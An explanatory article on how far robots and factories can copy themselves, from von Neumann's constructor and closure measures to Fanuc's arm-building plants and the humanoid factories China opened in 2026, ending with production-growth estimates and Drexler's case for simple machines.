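# Levels of robot self-replication, from robot arms that build robot arms to robots that could build a factory on the Moon

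## What counts as a robot making a robot

Robot self-replication means that a robot, or a group of machines, makes a working copy of itself. People use the term, and looser ones like "robots building robots", for very different things. At one end of the range, an industrial robot arm assembles another arm of the same model from delivered motors, castings and circuit boards, as happens in factories run by the Japanese company Fanuc. At the other end, a group of general-purpose robots sent to the Moon would dig up soil, refine metal from it, make parts from the metal and build a factory that produces more robots. General-purpose robots can do many different physical tasks, including new ones, without anyone rebuilding them for each. Nobody has built a lunar factory like this, but NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating one is near this end of the range.

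There is no agreed list of the steps in between, partly because self-replication does not seem to be a yes-or-no matter. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) treats it as a "continuously valued property", and NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of that 1980 design study, had already placed reproduction along "a broad continuum of complexity". A continuum has no natural dividing points, so anyone who wants levels has to choose where to divide it. Webster and Malcolm (2012) reviewed several existing classifications and found that they share one theme, which is how much the reproducing thing relies on its surroundings. But surroundings can supply parts, power, designs or decisions, and a machine may need no help with one of these and total help with another. In November 2026, *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*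 (2026) still called the current notion of self-replication "highly informal".

### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machines that build machines in lectures he gave in 1948 and 1949. Animals and plants produce offspring as complicated as themselves, but he began with an apparent reason why machines could not. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes, and it seems that it has to be, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the means of acting on that description. By this reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before.

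His solution, which he set out in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the 1948 lecture, needs four things. The first is a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives. The second is a copier, B, which duplicates any description without acting on it. A controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order. The fourth is the set of instructions, written φ(X) for a machine X. None of the four can reproduce by itself. Now let X be the three machines together, A + B + C, and give them their own description. Then:

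1. C starts A, which follows φ(A + B + C) and builds a second A + B + C, with an empty slot for instructions.
2. C starts B, which copies φ(A + B + C).
3. C puts the copy into the slot of the new machine and cuts the new machine loose.

There are now two complete systems. The description does not have to include a description of itself, and so on without end, because the system uses it in two ways, first as orders to carry out and then as a string of marks to duplicate. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of the field, call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox, and note that cells use the information in DNA in the same two ways. The system can also make a product. If the description includes any other machine D, the system makes a D each time it copies itself.

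In his 1949 lectures, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann imagined a self-reproducing machine floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of ready-made parts. It catches a part, tests what kind it is, and joins it on. Arthur Burks, who edited the book, reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who had heard von Neumann speak in 1948. Four of them handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a welding device, a cutting device, and a "muscle" that contracts. Von Neumann left fuel and energy for later, and Burks named this the kinematic model because it deals with movement, contact and positioning but not with force or energy.

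The argument explains how a self-copying machine could be organised once it has parts, but not where the parts come from. Von Neumann said that taking them as given throws "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also saw that the choice of parts determines how hard the task is. Parts that are too large already do everything that needed explaining, while parts as small as atoms leave one stuck in chemistry and physics. He knew of no rigorous rule for choosing between these extremes, only common sense.

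The 1980 study team described an extreme case. In a long row of industrial arms, every arm is finished, except that all but the first lack a fuse. The first arm takes a fuse from a passing conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. There are now two identical working robots instead of one, so in some sense the arm has reproduced itself, although nearly all the difficulty lay in making the neighbour. An arm that assembles another from forty delivered components does more, and a machine that starts from lunar soil does vastly more, but von Neumann's scheme fits all three. Current usage is just as broad. *Robotic Budding* (2026) applies the term "physical self-reproduction" to robots that collect ready-made modules and join them into further robots.

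### From a finished joint back to ore

"Making" a robot can refer to three kinds of work. A robot joint with a housing, a bearing, an electric motor and a control chip shows how they differ.

Assembly means joining finished parts into a working machine. A person or machine presses the bearing into the housing, bolts the motor on, and plugs in the board that carries the chip. Von Neumann's floating machine does this work, and existing robot arms are better suited to it than to the other two.

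Fabrication means making those parts from refined material, and each of the four has different requirements. A foundry can cast the housing from aluminium alloy and a milling machine can finish it. The bearing needs hardened steel balls and rings, ground to within a few thousandths of a millimetre or better. The motor needs insulated copper wire, thin sheets of silicon steel, and usually magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. The chip needs hundreds of successive steps on a wafer of almost perfectly pure silicon, in some of the world's most expensive factories.

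Extraction means mining raw material and refining it into something parts can be made from. On Earth, the housing starts as bauxite, the bearing as iron ore and chromium ore, the motor as copper ore and rare-earth minerals whose elements are laborious to separate, and the chip as quartz. On the Moon, the starting material is regolith, the loose soil and broken rock that covers the surface. NASA's table of average composition for the maria, the dark lunar plains, lists the soil as about 13% iron, 7% aluminium and 20% silicon by mass, so there looks to be enough aluminium for the housing. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. Even a refinery that lost none of it would have to process roughly 70 tonnes of soil to produce a kilogram, so it would make more sense to wind the motor with aluminium or bring copper from Earth.

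A factory can make some of its parts from raw material and receive others finished. It might dig and refine the material for its housings and cast them itself, but only plug in chips made elsewhere. Such a factory fabricates its housings but not its chips, which is one reason assembly, fabrication and extraction do not by themselves make a set of levels.

### Closure

Engineers use the word closure for the degree to which a system supplies its own needs for replication. NASA divided it into matter, energy and information. It helps to split two of these further, which gives five:

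- *Materials*: can the system obtain every substance that goes into a copy?
- *Parts*: can it turn those substances into every component?
- *Energy*: can it generate enough power, in the right forms, to do the work?
- *Information*: does it hold all the designs, programs and instructions?
- *Control*: can it run the process, notice faults and decide what to do about them?

NASA put control under information, and gave supervision from Earth as an example of partial closure. But control takes more than stored information, because a factory could have a perfect set of drawings and still need a person to work out why the furnace has jammed. People disagree about how much weight control deserves. Freitas and Merkle hold that a manufacturing economy which produces all of its own structure is properly called self-replicating even under teleoperation, with people steering the machines from a distance.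 That is a reasonable convention for an engineer counting launches to the Moon, but a system that meets it might still be unable to carry on without people.

Full closure is hard because adding a machine to make a missing part adds more parts that the factory must make. For example, a factory that can't make bearings could add a grinding machine, but it would then have to make the machine's spindle, motor and abrasive wheel. According to NASA's team, the list of parts the factory must make grows forever if making each part requires, on average, one or more new parts not yet on the list. If the average is below one, the list eventually ends and closure is possible. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

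Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which the company began to build in 1918, came close to closure on a large scale, but only for making cars. It took in iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber and turned out finished cars, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure in the fabrication and assembly of car parts. To replicate itself, the complex would also have had to make furnaces, presses and a railway like its own, and build a second River Rouge with them.

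### Ninety-five per cent of what?

A closure fraction is the share of a copy that the system makes for itself. Reports often give it as a bare percentage, which means very little. The parts list below is an invented example for a 100-kilogram robot.

| Parts | Source | Mass (kg) | Number of parts | Kinds of part | Value ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame and housings | made on site | 60 | 50 | 15 | 1,500 |
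| Shafts, gears, fasteners | made on site | 25 | 600 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Wire and motor windings | made on site | 10 | 50 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Bearings and magnets | delivered | 4 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Sensors | delivered | 0.7 | 50 | 15 | 5,000 |
| Chips and other electronics | delivered | 0.3 | 150 | 35 | 9,000 |
| **Share made on site** | | **95%** | **70%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The same system is 95% closed by mass, 70% by number of parts, 40% by kinds of part and 20% by value. If the factory starts making bearings and magnets, closure by mass rises to 99%, which sounds nearly complete, but closure by kinds of part reaches only 50% and closure by value only 30%. Closure by mass is also easy to inflate. Adding 100 kilograms of factory-made ballast to the 100-kilogram robot would raise the original 95% to 97.5%, but exactly the same parts would still have to be delivered.

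None of the four measures suits every purpose. Mass is useful for space projects, where transport is the main cost. At 96% closure by mass, only 4% of the material has to be shipped. But mass is a poor guide to independence, because a robot missing a 2-gram chip does not work. The kinds of part still missing are a better guide. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a lunar factory designer, Pineda, who aimed for 99% self-replication by weight. The remaining 1% was to include lubricants, dopants for solar cells, communication equipment and the control electronics a robot needs to work. "Closure" is sometimes used even more loosely. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) claims 100% closure for a system that depends on a stock of delivered supplies, but only until the stock runs out.

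### Vitamins, seeds and replication time

The delivered rows of the table are what engineers call vitamins, parts that a replicating system cannot make and must receive from outside. The name comes from nutrition, since humans can reproduce but have to eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make in their bodies. Typical vitamins are chips, sensors, motors and precision bearings, and chips head nearly every list. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer named Friedman, who explained that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips. A system that made its own chips would spend much of its effort copying the chip plant. For the same reason, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) judges nearly full closure "vastly easier to achieve" than full closure. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) concludes that a space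 probe could in theory copy all its systems, but proposes carrying some components from Earth, including the laser optics for its 3D printers.

Replicators that need vitamins can multiply only as long as the supply lasts. In the asteroid design just mentioned, the shipment contains enough vitamins for 3,000 replicators, so the population stops growing at that number unless another shipment arrives.

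A seed is the first set of machines delivered to a site, from which the rest is meant to grow. It may be one robot or many. Freitas and Merkle distinguish a single machine that builds a copy of itself from a factory of specialised machines that cannot copy themselves individually but can together make every machine in the factory. NASA's 100-ton seed was a factory of this kind. The "self" in self-replication is then the whole factory, so a closure fraction for one of its robots would be irrelevant.

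Replication time is the time a system needs to produce one complete copy of itself. NASA assumed that the 100-ton seed would spend its first year only unpacking and setting itself up, then produce 100 tons a year of the same materials it was made from, which gives a replication time of one year. Replication time can also be defined to include the setup year. If every new factory needs a setup year too, the population of factories grows much more slowly.

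Replication time is easy to confuse with the pace of a production line. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant where humanoid robots help make humanoid robots, on a line designed to finish one about every ten minutes. That interval between finished products is called the takt time. As the Russian-language outlet MixNews pointed out in *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), it doesn't measure how long each robot spends in the factory, because many are on the line at once. If each took two days, 288 unfinished robots would be on the line at any moment, and one would still be finished every ten minutes. The plant's replication time is different from both of these, since it is the time the plant's machines would need to build another such plant, which they currently cannot do.

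## Fanuc's factories, where robot arms assemble robot arms

Fanuc makes industrial robot arms, their motors and controls, and some of the machine tools that cut and mould their parts. It opened its first robot-making factory in 1981, after the Japanese government had spent several years promoting the idea of factories without workers.

Between 1973 and 1976, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study called "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing". According to Freitas and Merkle, the proposed factory would make about 2,000 different parts and run around the clock with ten people instead of about 750. The goals included "expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction". A seven-year national research programme followed, with 12 billion yen (about $57 million) in funding, but it focused on flexible manufacturing systems, which are production lines that can switch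 quickly between products.

### The plant of 1981 and its successor

In September 1980 the company, then named Fujitsu Fanuc, announced a $38 million robot factory near Lake Yamanaka, close to Mount Fuji. The factory started work in January 1981. Fanuc expected it to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other electronic equipment in the first year, with only 100 supervisory staff. Within five years, partly by using some of its own robots there, the company hoped to reach $300 million a year with 200 people, less than a tenth of the staff an ordinary machine factory would need for that output. On this plan, output would have doubled roughly every two and a half years. Freitas and Merkle give no figures for the plant's actual output.

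Nobody was present for one or two of the three daily shifts. Freitas and Merkle write that robots there made other robots "virtually without human intervention", but this may overstate it. The company history in Fanuc's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) lists a Fuji Factory built in 1980, evidently the same plant, and records its achievement as unmanned machining at night. Machining means cutting metal parts to shape, which is much easier to run unattended than assembly. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) then reported on a new factory where many robots assembled motors. The word "switches" suggests that people had done most of the assembly until then. *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) describes what looks like the same plant, where robots both loaded the machine tools and assembled the motors.

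The first plant apparently lost money, and Fanuc eventually shut it down, according to an engineer named Toth-Fejel, whom Freitas and Merkle cite. They give no date or accounts, and Fanuc's own history doesn't mention a closure, though a company might well leave that out. If Toth-Fejel is right, the plant's failure counts against a common hope of the time, that using robots to build robots would make them cheaper, people would find more uses for cheaper robots, and the extra demand would pay for more automation.

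Fanuc tried again in April 1998 with a new plant, where a single two-armed robot assembled smaller robots. It had a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors, because parts are never exactly in their programmed positions. The vision sensor located each part, and the force sensors detected problems such as a shaft pushing against the rim of a hole instead of sliding in, so that the robot could shift the shaft slightly. In another area, an automatic warehouse system supplied parts for assembling larger robots.

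Freitas and Merkle call the machines in this plant "effectively, self-replicating robots", since they can assemble robots like themselves if given the parts. The two-armed robot is a poor example, because it is described as making only smaller robots. The claim is more reasonable for the plant's robots as a group.

### One arm's route through the factories

In 2021 Fanuc was making around 8,000 robots a month in Japan and had capacity for 11,000, according to *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*, a notice from the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Fanuc shipped its millionth robot in 2023. The group had 10,113 employees, including engineers, sales staff and repair staff as well as factory workers, according to its March corporate profile (Fanuc, 2026). The workforce grew by 60% between 2016 and 2025, while sales grew by 28%, but these figures don't show how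 the number of factory workers changed.

The table below traces one arm through the factories, based on the corporate profile and the company's web page *Introduction of Factories*. "Presumably" marks steps that Fanuc doesn't state explicitly.

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Refining aluminium, steel and copper | Outside suppliers, presumably |
| Casting the arm's housings | Outside foundries, presumably (Fanuc's die-casting factory makes motor parts) |
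| Machining the castings | Machine tools that robots load and unload, with nobody present for long periods at night and on weekends |
| Making bearings and chips | Outside suppliers, presumably for bearings (Fanuc lists no bearing or chip factory) |
| Casting, pressing and turning motor parts | Robots and automatic machines |
| Assembling, testing and packing motors | Mostly robots and automatic equipment |
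| Assembling and testing the amplifiers that drive the motors | Robots, at every step |
| Washing, masking and painting | Robots |
| Final assembly | A large number of robots |
| Testing | Automatic transport to the test area, then automatic tests and an inspection before shipping |
| Designing the arm and the line, programming, purchasing, major repairs | People, with the help of software |

In June 2024 Fanuc moved two older factories into one that makes motor parts. Machines there do everything from supplying the material to machining, cleaning, inspecting and shipping the parts, and they even change the jaws that grip the metal in a lathe. People evidently still work there, since Fanuc says it designed the building with workers in mind and improved the ventilation to keep cutting-fluid mist out of the air.

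People help to build Fanuc's machine tools, according to the 2026 profile, although Fanuc said in a 2021 press release that its robots make robots, controllers and machine tools in "fully automated factories". Workers assemble the heavy parts of Fanuc's plastic-moulding machines together with collaborative robots, which are arms designed to be safe to work beside. People also help to assemble the spindles of its machining centres. The moulding machines make plastic parts for Fanuc's robots, so even if nobody touches an arm during final assembly, people have helped to build the machines that made some of its parts.

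Still, unlike Ford's River Rouge, Fanuc makes some of its own production machinery: robots, moulding machines and small machining centres, plus the controls and motors that run them. Freitas and Merkle mention a similar case at Yamazaki Mazak, a Japanese company whose production systems use machine tools to make components for more machine tools of the same kinds.

Fanuc relies on suppliers for many "vitamins", the parts its factories don't make themselves. Answering questions about its results on 31 July, Fanuc (2026) said it was waiting longer for semiconductors, other electronics and a wide range of materials, including mechanical parts. It was looking for substitute components and for second and third suppliers, and some customers in China had bought from competitors instead. The delays mainly affected factory controls and motors, and Fanuc said it had room to make more robots. But its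 robots contain the same kinds of motors and electronics, so a long enough shortage would presumably stop robot production too.

Fanuc isn't close to supplying its own energy either. It has 8.6 megawatts of solar panels, but it reported emissions of about 68,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from purchased energy in the year to March 2025.

### More arms, but not more factories

According to the IFR, thousands of robots work in Fanuc's factories. If the number is below 8,000, the factories made at least as many robots each month in 2021 as they used. That would be a replication time of a month or less, counting only the robots.

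But the factories do not double every month, because more arms would not supply the buildings, lathes and parts that a second set of factories would need. Fanuc would also need buyers for the extra robots. In the July 2026 answers, the company said it could meet expected demand by adding equipment to existing buildings, and would consider new buildings if demand rose further.

In March, Fanuc (2026) announced that it would spend $90 million on land and a new building in Michigan. The building will have about 78,000 square metres of floor space, with room for possible robot production. Fanuc America (2026) expects to finish it in late 2027 and add 225 jobs. Fanuc's managers chose to build it, and people will do most of the work of getting it ready.

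People also have to work out how the robots should do each job. Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that most robotic assembly is specific to one product, and that engineers have to develop and debug each process. Fanuc makes this easier by designing its products for automated production. For example, designers might taper the end of a shaft so that a robot can insert it, or combine two parts into one. Some of the intelligence that seems to be in the assembly line therefore comes from the people who designed the parts.

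Early thinking about automatic factories had a similar gap. In the early 1970s Merchant, an American manufacturing researcher, divided the work of a fully automatic factory into seven functions: product design, production planning, forming parts, handling materials, assembly, inspection, and organising the information about all of these. At Fanuc, robots and other machines now do much of the forming, handling, assembly and inspection. A factory that automated all seven functions could run itself, but they don't include building another factory unless a factory is the product.

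### What an unattended shift says about closure

Factories that run with nobody present are often called "lights-out" factories, because machines don't need lighting. Freitas and Merkle describe a small example, a machine tool company in Leicester, England. An operator sets up the machines at 6 p.m. and checks them at 9 p.m., and they then run alone until 7 a.m. They can run for those ten hours because someone has already loaded the metal, fitted the tools and chosen the programs. An unattended shift can last only until the prepared work runs out or a machine has a fault it can't handle.

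Fanuc has greatly extended how long its machines can run unattended. Its company history says that in 2002 it put robot cells into practical use that could run unmanned for 720 hours, or 30 days. Freitas and Merkle give 72 hours for a cell that Fanuc announced in June of that year, so either one figure is a mistake or they refer to different equipment. A robot cell is a group of machine tools with a robot to load them, so neither figure is evidence that Fanuc assembles robots for days without people. Fanuc was still working towards running its factories for longer without people in October 2024, according to its *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2024).

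Assembly is harder to run unattended because it has many small steps that can fail. Yaskawa, another Japanese robot maker, has a factory where AI-equipped robots assemble other robots. The factory reached full operation in July 2026. In *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026), the local news site Fukuoka Now reports that letting the robots retry on their own raised the success rate for fastening screws from 99% to more than 99.9%.

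Small differences in reliability add up over a whole arm. Suppose an arm has 200 screws, and each one succeeds or fails independently. At a 99% success rate, two screws fail per arm on average, and only about 13% of arms are built without a failure. At 99.9%, about 82% are. If every failure needs a person, a line that builds 100 arms overnight would need help about 200 times at 99% and 20 times at 99.9%, so someone would have to be there even at the higher rate.

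So an unattended shift is some evidence of closure, but only in control, and mostly in routine control. It shows that the machines can run for a while and cope with common faults, but not that they could diagnose a new fault, replace a broken machine or change the design. It also doesn't show where the materials and parts come from. A line that makes nappies, for example, could run all night without being any closer to making another nappy line.

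Freitas and Merkle sometimes use a loose standard for self-replication. They describe an IBM factory in Texas that made keyboards without anyone touching them, and suggest that it was arguably "partially self-replicating" because the factory's own computers had keyboards. That standard would also include a light bulb factory that used its own bulbs.

They also consider the reverse case, a factory with all the tools and machines needed to make itself, but with people operating them. It would lack only control closure, and they are willing to call it self-replicating. Their closest example comes from Science Network, a company that sold small factories in 12-metre shipping containers. It also designed a $3.2 million assembly plant that was supposed to make 1,872 of these container factories a year, in more than 700 varieties, including ones that would make machine tools, ball bearings, generators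 or batteries.

If the small factories could together produce a second assembly plant, the system would be closer to copying itself than Fanuc's is, even with people working every shift. Freitas and Merkle found nothing published on whether they could, but thought it plausible given how varied the factories are. One reason for doubt is that none of the kinds of factory they list makes electronics.

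## The humanoid robot factories opened in 2026

Fanuc's arms stay in one place, and engineers arrange the work around them. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, and their makers want them to work wherever people do. If a humanoid could do every job in the factory that makes it, the factory's own products could staff it. Several Chinese companies opened humanoid factories in 2026, and one of them, UBTECH, advertises its new plant as a place where robots build robots.

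### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH started production in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. The 14,000-square-metre plant makes two-legged and wheeled robots in the company's Walker S and Cruzr series. Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, which relies on UBTECH's own statement, says that two Cruzr models unload pallets, stack boxes, and load and carry materials. *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) explains that 3D vision lets these robots handle shifted boxes and unusually shaped stacks. Final assembly depends instead on collaborative arms, lifting arms for heavy parts, driverless carts and rotating worktables.

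People also work at the plant. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) describes the Cruzr robots as working alongside human staff, and *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, an article on a Vietnamese news site, says that the collaborative arms help workers tighten screws. UBTECH doesn't seem to have disclosed how many people the plant employs, or what share of the work robots do without them. None of these accounts describes a humanoid joining the parts of another humanoid together. The slogan is true in that humanoids help make humanoids, but they seem to do so mostly by carrying materials.

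The screws give some idea of how hard the rest of the job is. According to 张 and 刘, each robot has more than 2,000 of them, in over 50 sizes, and the plant uses a special system to supply them, control the tightening force and record the result. Even at the 99.9% success rate that Yaskawa reported for its robots, two screws per humanoid would fail on average, and only about 14% of humanoids would be finished without a failure. As at Fanuc, people made the assembly easier by changing the product. UBTECH's next model, the Walker S3, has half as many screws as its predecessor, according to *Представлен UBTech Walker S3* (2026), and UBTECH says this generation is 40% less complex to assemble. With 1,000 screws, about 37% of robots would be finished without a failure.

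UBTECH also says that more than 93% of the Walker S3's components are "localised", which means that they come from China. This is not a closure fraction, because the figure would be the same if other companies made every component. UBTECH lists sub-assembly, final assembly, testing and storage as the stages at Liuzhou, so the plant apparently makes few or none of its own parts. Pang Jianxin, a UBTECH vice president, told Global Times that without the Chinese supply chain it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce complex components at a competitive cost.

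### One robot every ten minutes

UBTECH designed the line for a takt time (the interval between finished robots) of ten minutes and plans to make more than 10,000 robots a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. A plant working one shift a day, five days a week, would make them in under ten months, so the plan seems to assume a single shift with some time to spare. If the plant ran around the clock all year, it would make more than 52,000.

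Neither the ten minutes nor the 208 shifts is a replication time. Making one robot takes much longer than ten minutes, because testing alone takes more than four hours. At full pace, at least 24 robots would be in testing at any moment. The 208 shifts would produce 10,000 robots, but a second plant would need a building, lifting arms, carts, worktables, tightening stations, an automated warehouse and the software that runs them. The Cruzr robots are the only machines working in Liuzhou that UBTECH lists among the plant's products. If 100 of them work there (UBTECH hasn't given a number), the line could make another 100 in about 17 hours, but, as with Fanuc's arms, more robots would not supply the rest of a second plant.

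According to Shenzhen Government Online, Leju Robotics' pilot line can assemble a small research robot in two hours, while its larger line in Foshan finishes a robot every 30 minutes. If each robot in Foshan also takes two hours to assemble, four are on the line at once.

The table compares the takt times that four companies designed their production lines to meet. The figure for EngineAI, a company in Shenzhen, comes from HK01's *優必選工廠每10分鐘落線一台機械人 深圳衝刺｢人形機械人｣第一城*, and the figure for the carmaker XPeng comes from Faisal's *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (2026).

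| Line | Start | Designed takt time | Running time for 10,000 robots | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leju, Foshan | March 2026 | 30 minutes | 5,000 hours | 625 |
| EngineAI, Shenzhen | May 2026 | 15 minutes | 2,500 hours | 313 |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | September 2026 | 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | 208 |
| XPeng | Planned for January 2027 | 2.5 minutes | 417 hours | 52 |

These are all design figures, and real output may be far lower. UBTECH doesn't appear to have published an output figure for Liuzhou since the opening. Nearly four weeks after the opening, ITHome's *优必选机器人再进车企* (2026) still gave only the design rate. The company's targets may also have slipped. In March, CnTechPost's *UBTech partners with Siemens to accelerate mass production of humanoid robots* (2026) reported a goal of more than 10,000 industrial humanoids in 2026. By the end of November, according to UDN's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地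 整機出口將翻倍增長* (2026), the goal was more than 10,000 over 2026 and 2027 combined.

The plant may also have too few customers. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, a number the Liuzhou plant could make in about 19 shifts at its design pace. *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm* points out that capacity for 10,000 robots a year doesn't guarantee that many orders, and that UBTECH lost 338.8 million yuan in those six months on revenue of 1.27 billion.

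### Lines that build humanoids without humanoids

XPeng launched a production line for its IRON humanoid on 8 September 2026, four days before the Liuzhou opening. At the launch, an IRON went through automated final assembly and walked off the line. XPeng says more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes are automated, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

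XPeng may well have automated more of the assembly than UBTECH has, but it's hard to tell from this percentage. It counts a one-minute job the same as a one-hour job, and XPeng decides which processes are "core". The percentage also doesn't show whether humanoids do any of the work. XPeng plans to send the first robots to its own stores and industrial parks to greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items, none of which is production-line work. So fixed automation makes the humanoids, and they don't help build more of them.

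The German company Agile Robots uses robots in its Munich factory to assemble other robots, including parts of a humanoid called Agile ONE, while people still do the hardest jobs, such as the hands and final assembly (Koetsier, 2026, *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*). Koetsier doesn't say which robots do the assembling, but they are probably robot arms, which Agile Robots also makes. If so, the factory resembles Fanuc's, except that it also makes a humanoid.

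Humanoid workers matter for self-replication if the same robot can do many of the jobs that people still do, including jobs outside the production line. So far, humanoids have done few of these jobs. Whether humanoids work in these factories is a poor basis for ranking them, because a line of fixed machines that needed nobody present would have more control closure than a line where humanoids carried boxes to human assemblers.

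### What humanoids do in working factories

The American company Figure tested its Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture for welding. In November 2025 Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running, or about one every 50 seconds. This was real production work, but only one task, with the same few parts arriving in much the same way each time.

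Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, published a similar test in November 2026. Two of its CyberOne 02 humanoids took flexible side panels for a car's centre console out of a container, turned them the right way round and put them in a rack in the order the assembly line needed. They did this for 8 hours and 5 minutes of working time, with two breaks to recharge. *Два гуманоидных робота Xiaomi отработали на автомобильном заводе более 8 часов* (2026) reports that one robot dropped a panel, which another machine picked up. Xiaomi didn't say how many panels the robots handled, how many mistakes they made or how often people had to step in, so the test is evidence of their endurance but not their productivity.

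UBTECH has been more open about productivity. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). A slow robot can partly make up for this by working longer hours. At 40% of a person's pace, it would have to work 20 hours a day to match one eight-hour shift. That might be good enough for moving boxes, but Tam's figures don't cover tasks like threading cables through a robot's shoulder, which the Walker S2 may not be able to do at any speed.

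In each of the jobs at BMW, Xiaomi and Liuzhou, a humanoid picks something up in one place and puts it down in another, and someone else has chosen both places. This work is useful in any factory, including one that makes humanoids, but it's a small part of building a humanoid.

### How fast production could grow

If humanoids improved enough to do most manual work, demand for them would be enormous. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how quickly output could grow. It assumes that human engineers, managers and workers would run the factories, and mostly sets aside the possibility that robots would help build more robots.

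One of Denain and Rivière's methods was to look at past surges in demand. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. Soviet tank output grew 1.32-fold a year before the surge and 1.91-fold a year during it. From the most comparable cases, they concluded that a surge multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2.

They then applied this to humanoids, estimating that the world made about 16,000 in 2025 and assuming that output would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the surge begins. They expected output to be doubling every nine months by then, or growing about 2.5-fold per year. Multiplying this by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold growth per year. Three years of that would bring output to between 9 and 34 million a year, which they rounded to 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

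This method can't identify possible obstacles, so they also looked at factories and components. Tesla's Shanghai factory began trial production of cars eight months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière think a humanoid factory in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if money were no constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant might take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 10 million square metres of factory worldwide, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They based this on the target for a single American humanoid factory, cut by 40% because they suspected it was optimistic. The Liuzhou factory, which opened after they published, provides a rough check. If every factory made as many robots per square metre as UBTECH plans to make there, 10 million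 humanoids a year would take 14 million square metres, which is fairly close to their estimate.

Most components are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year. The exception is precision reducers, the gearboxes between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The humanoid in the study's parts list needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. The robot also needs four cycloidal reducers, and the world makes 2 million of those a year, which sets the same limit.

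Suppliers can expand, though, because reducers need micrometre precision but not the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think that in a surge, reducer output could grow 10-fold to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Considering both factories and reducers, they call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

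Their starting point may already be out of date. China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, over six times their estimate for the whole world in 2025. But people count very different machines as humanoids. The same article cites a market research firm that ranks AgiBot as the largest supplier in the first half of 2026, with about 8,400 shipped, yet UBTECH reports selling 16,123 humanoids in those months, of which only 921 were full-size. Many of the 100,000 are probably small consumer models, which would put less strain on the supply of large reducers and could do less factory work.

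The study leaves out robots building robots, but it estimates that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. If one humanoid could replace one worker, 120,000 of them would be 1.2% of a year's output, or between four and five days of production. Even if it took three humanoids to replace each worker, two weeks of production would be enough. So once humanoids can do assembly work, staffing the assembly plants with them would be easy, but it wouldn't raise output much if reducers were still scarce. Robots would make a bigger difference by doing work that the Cruzr robots in Liuzhou don't do, namely constructing factories and making components. Denain and Rivière expect both to speed up growth after the first few waves of production.

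### Chains of simple machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks humanoids are the wrong machines for mass production. In *Toward deep automation*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he calls them "needlessly costly, clumsy, and slow" and compares them with the simple machines that already do most of the work in factories.

His example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A general-purpose robot would perform them one after another, so 1,000 robots working in parallel would finish, on average, one product in the time of a single motion. A row of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion and passing the product along, would also finish one product per motion once the row was full. But a simple device might cost a hundredth as much as a robot and work ten times as fast, so the row would make 1,000 times as much for the same money.

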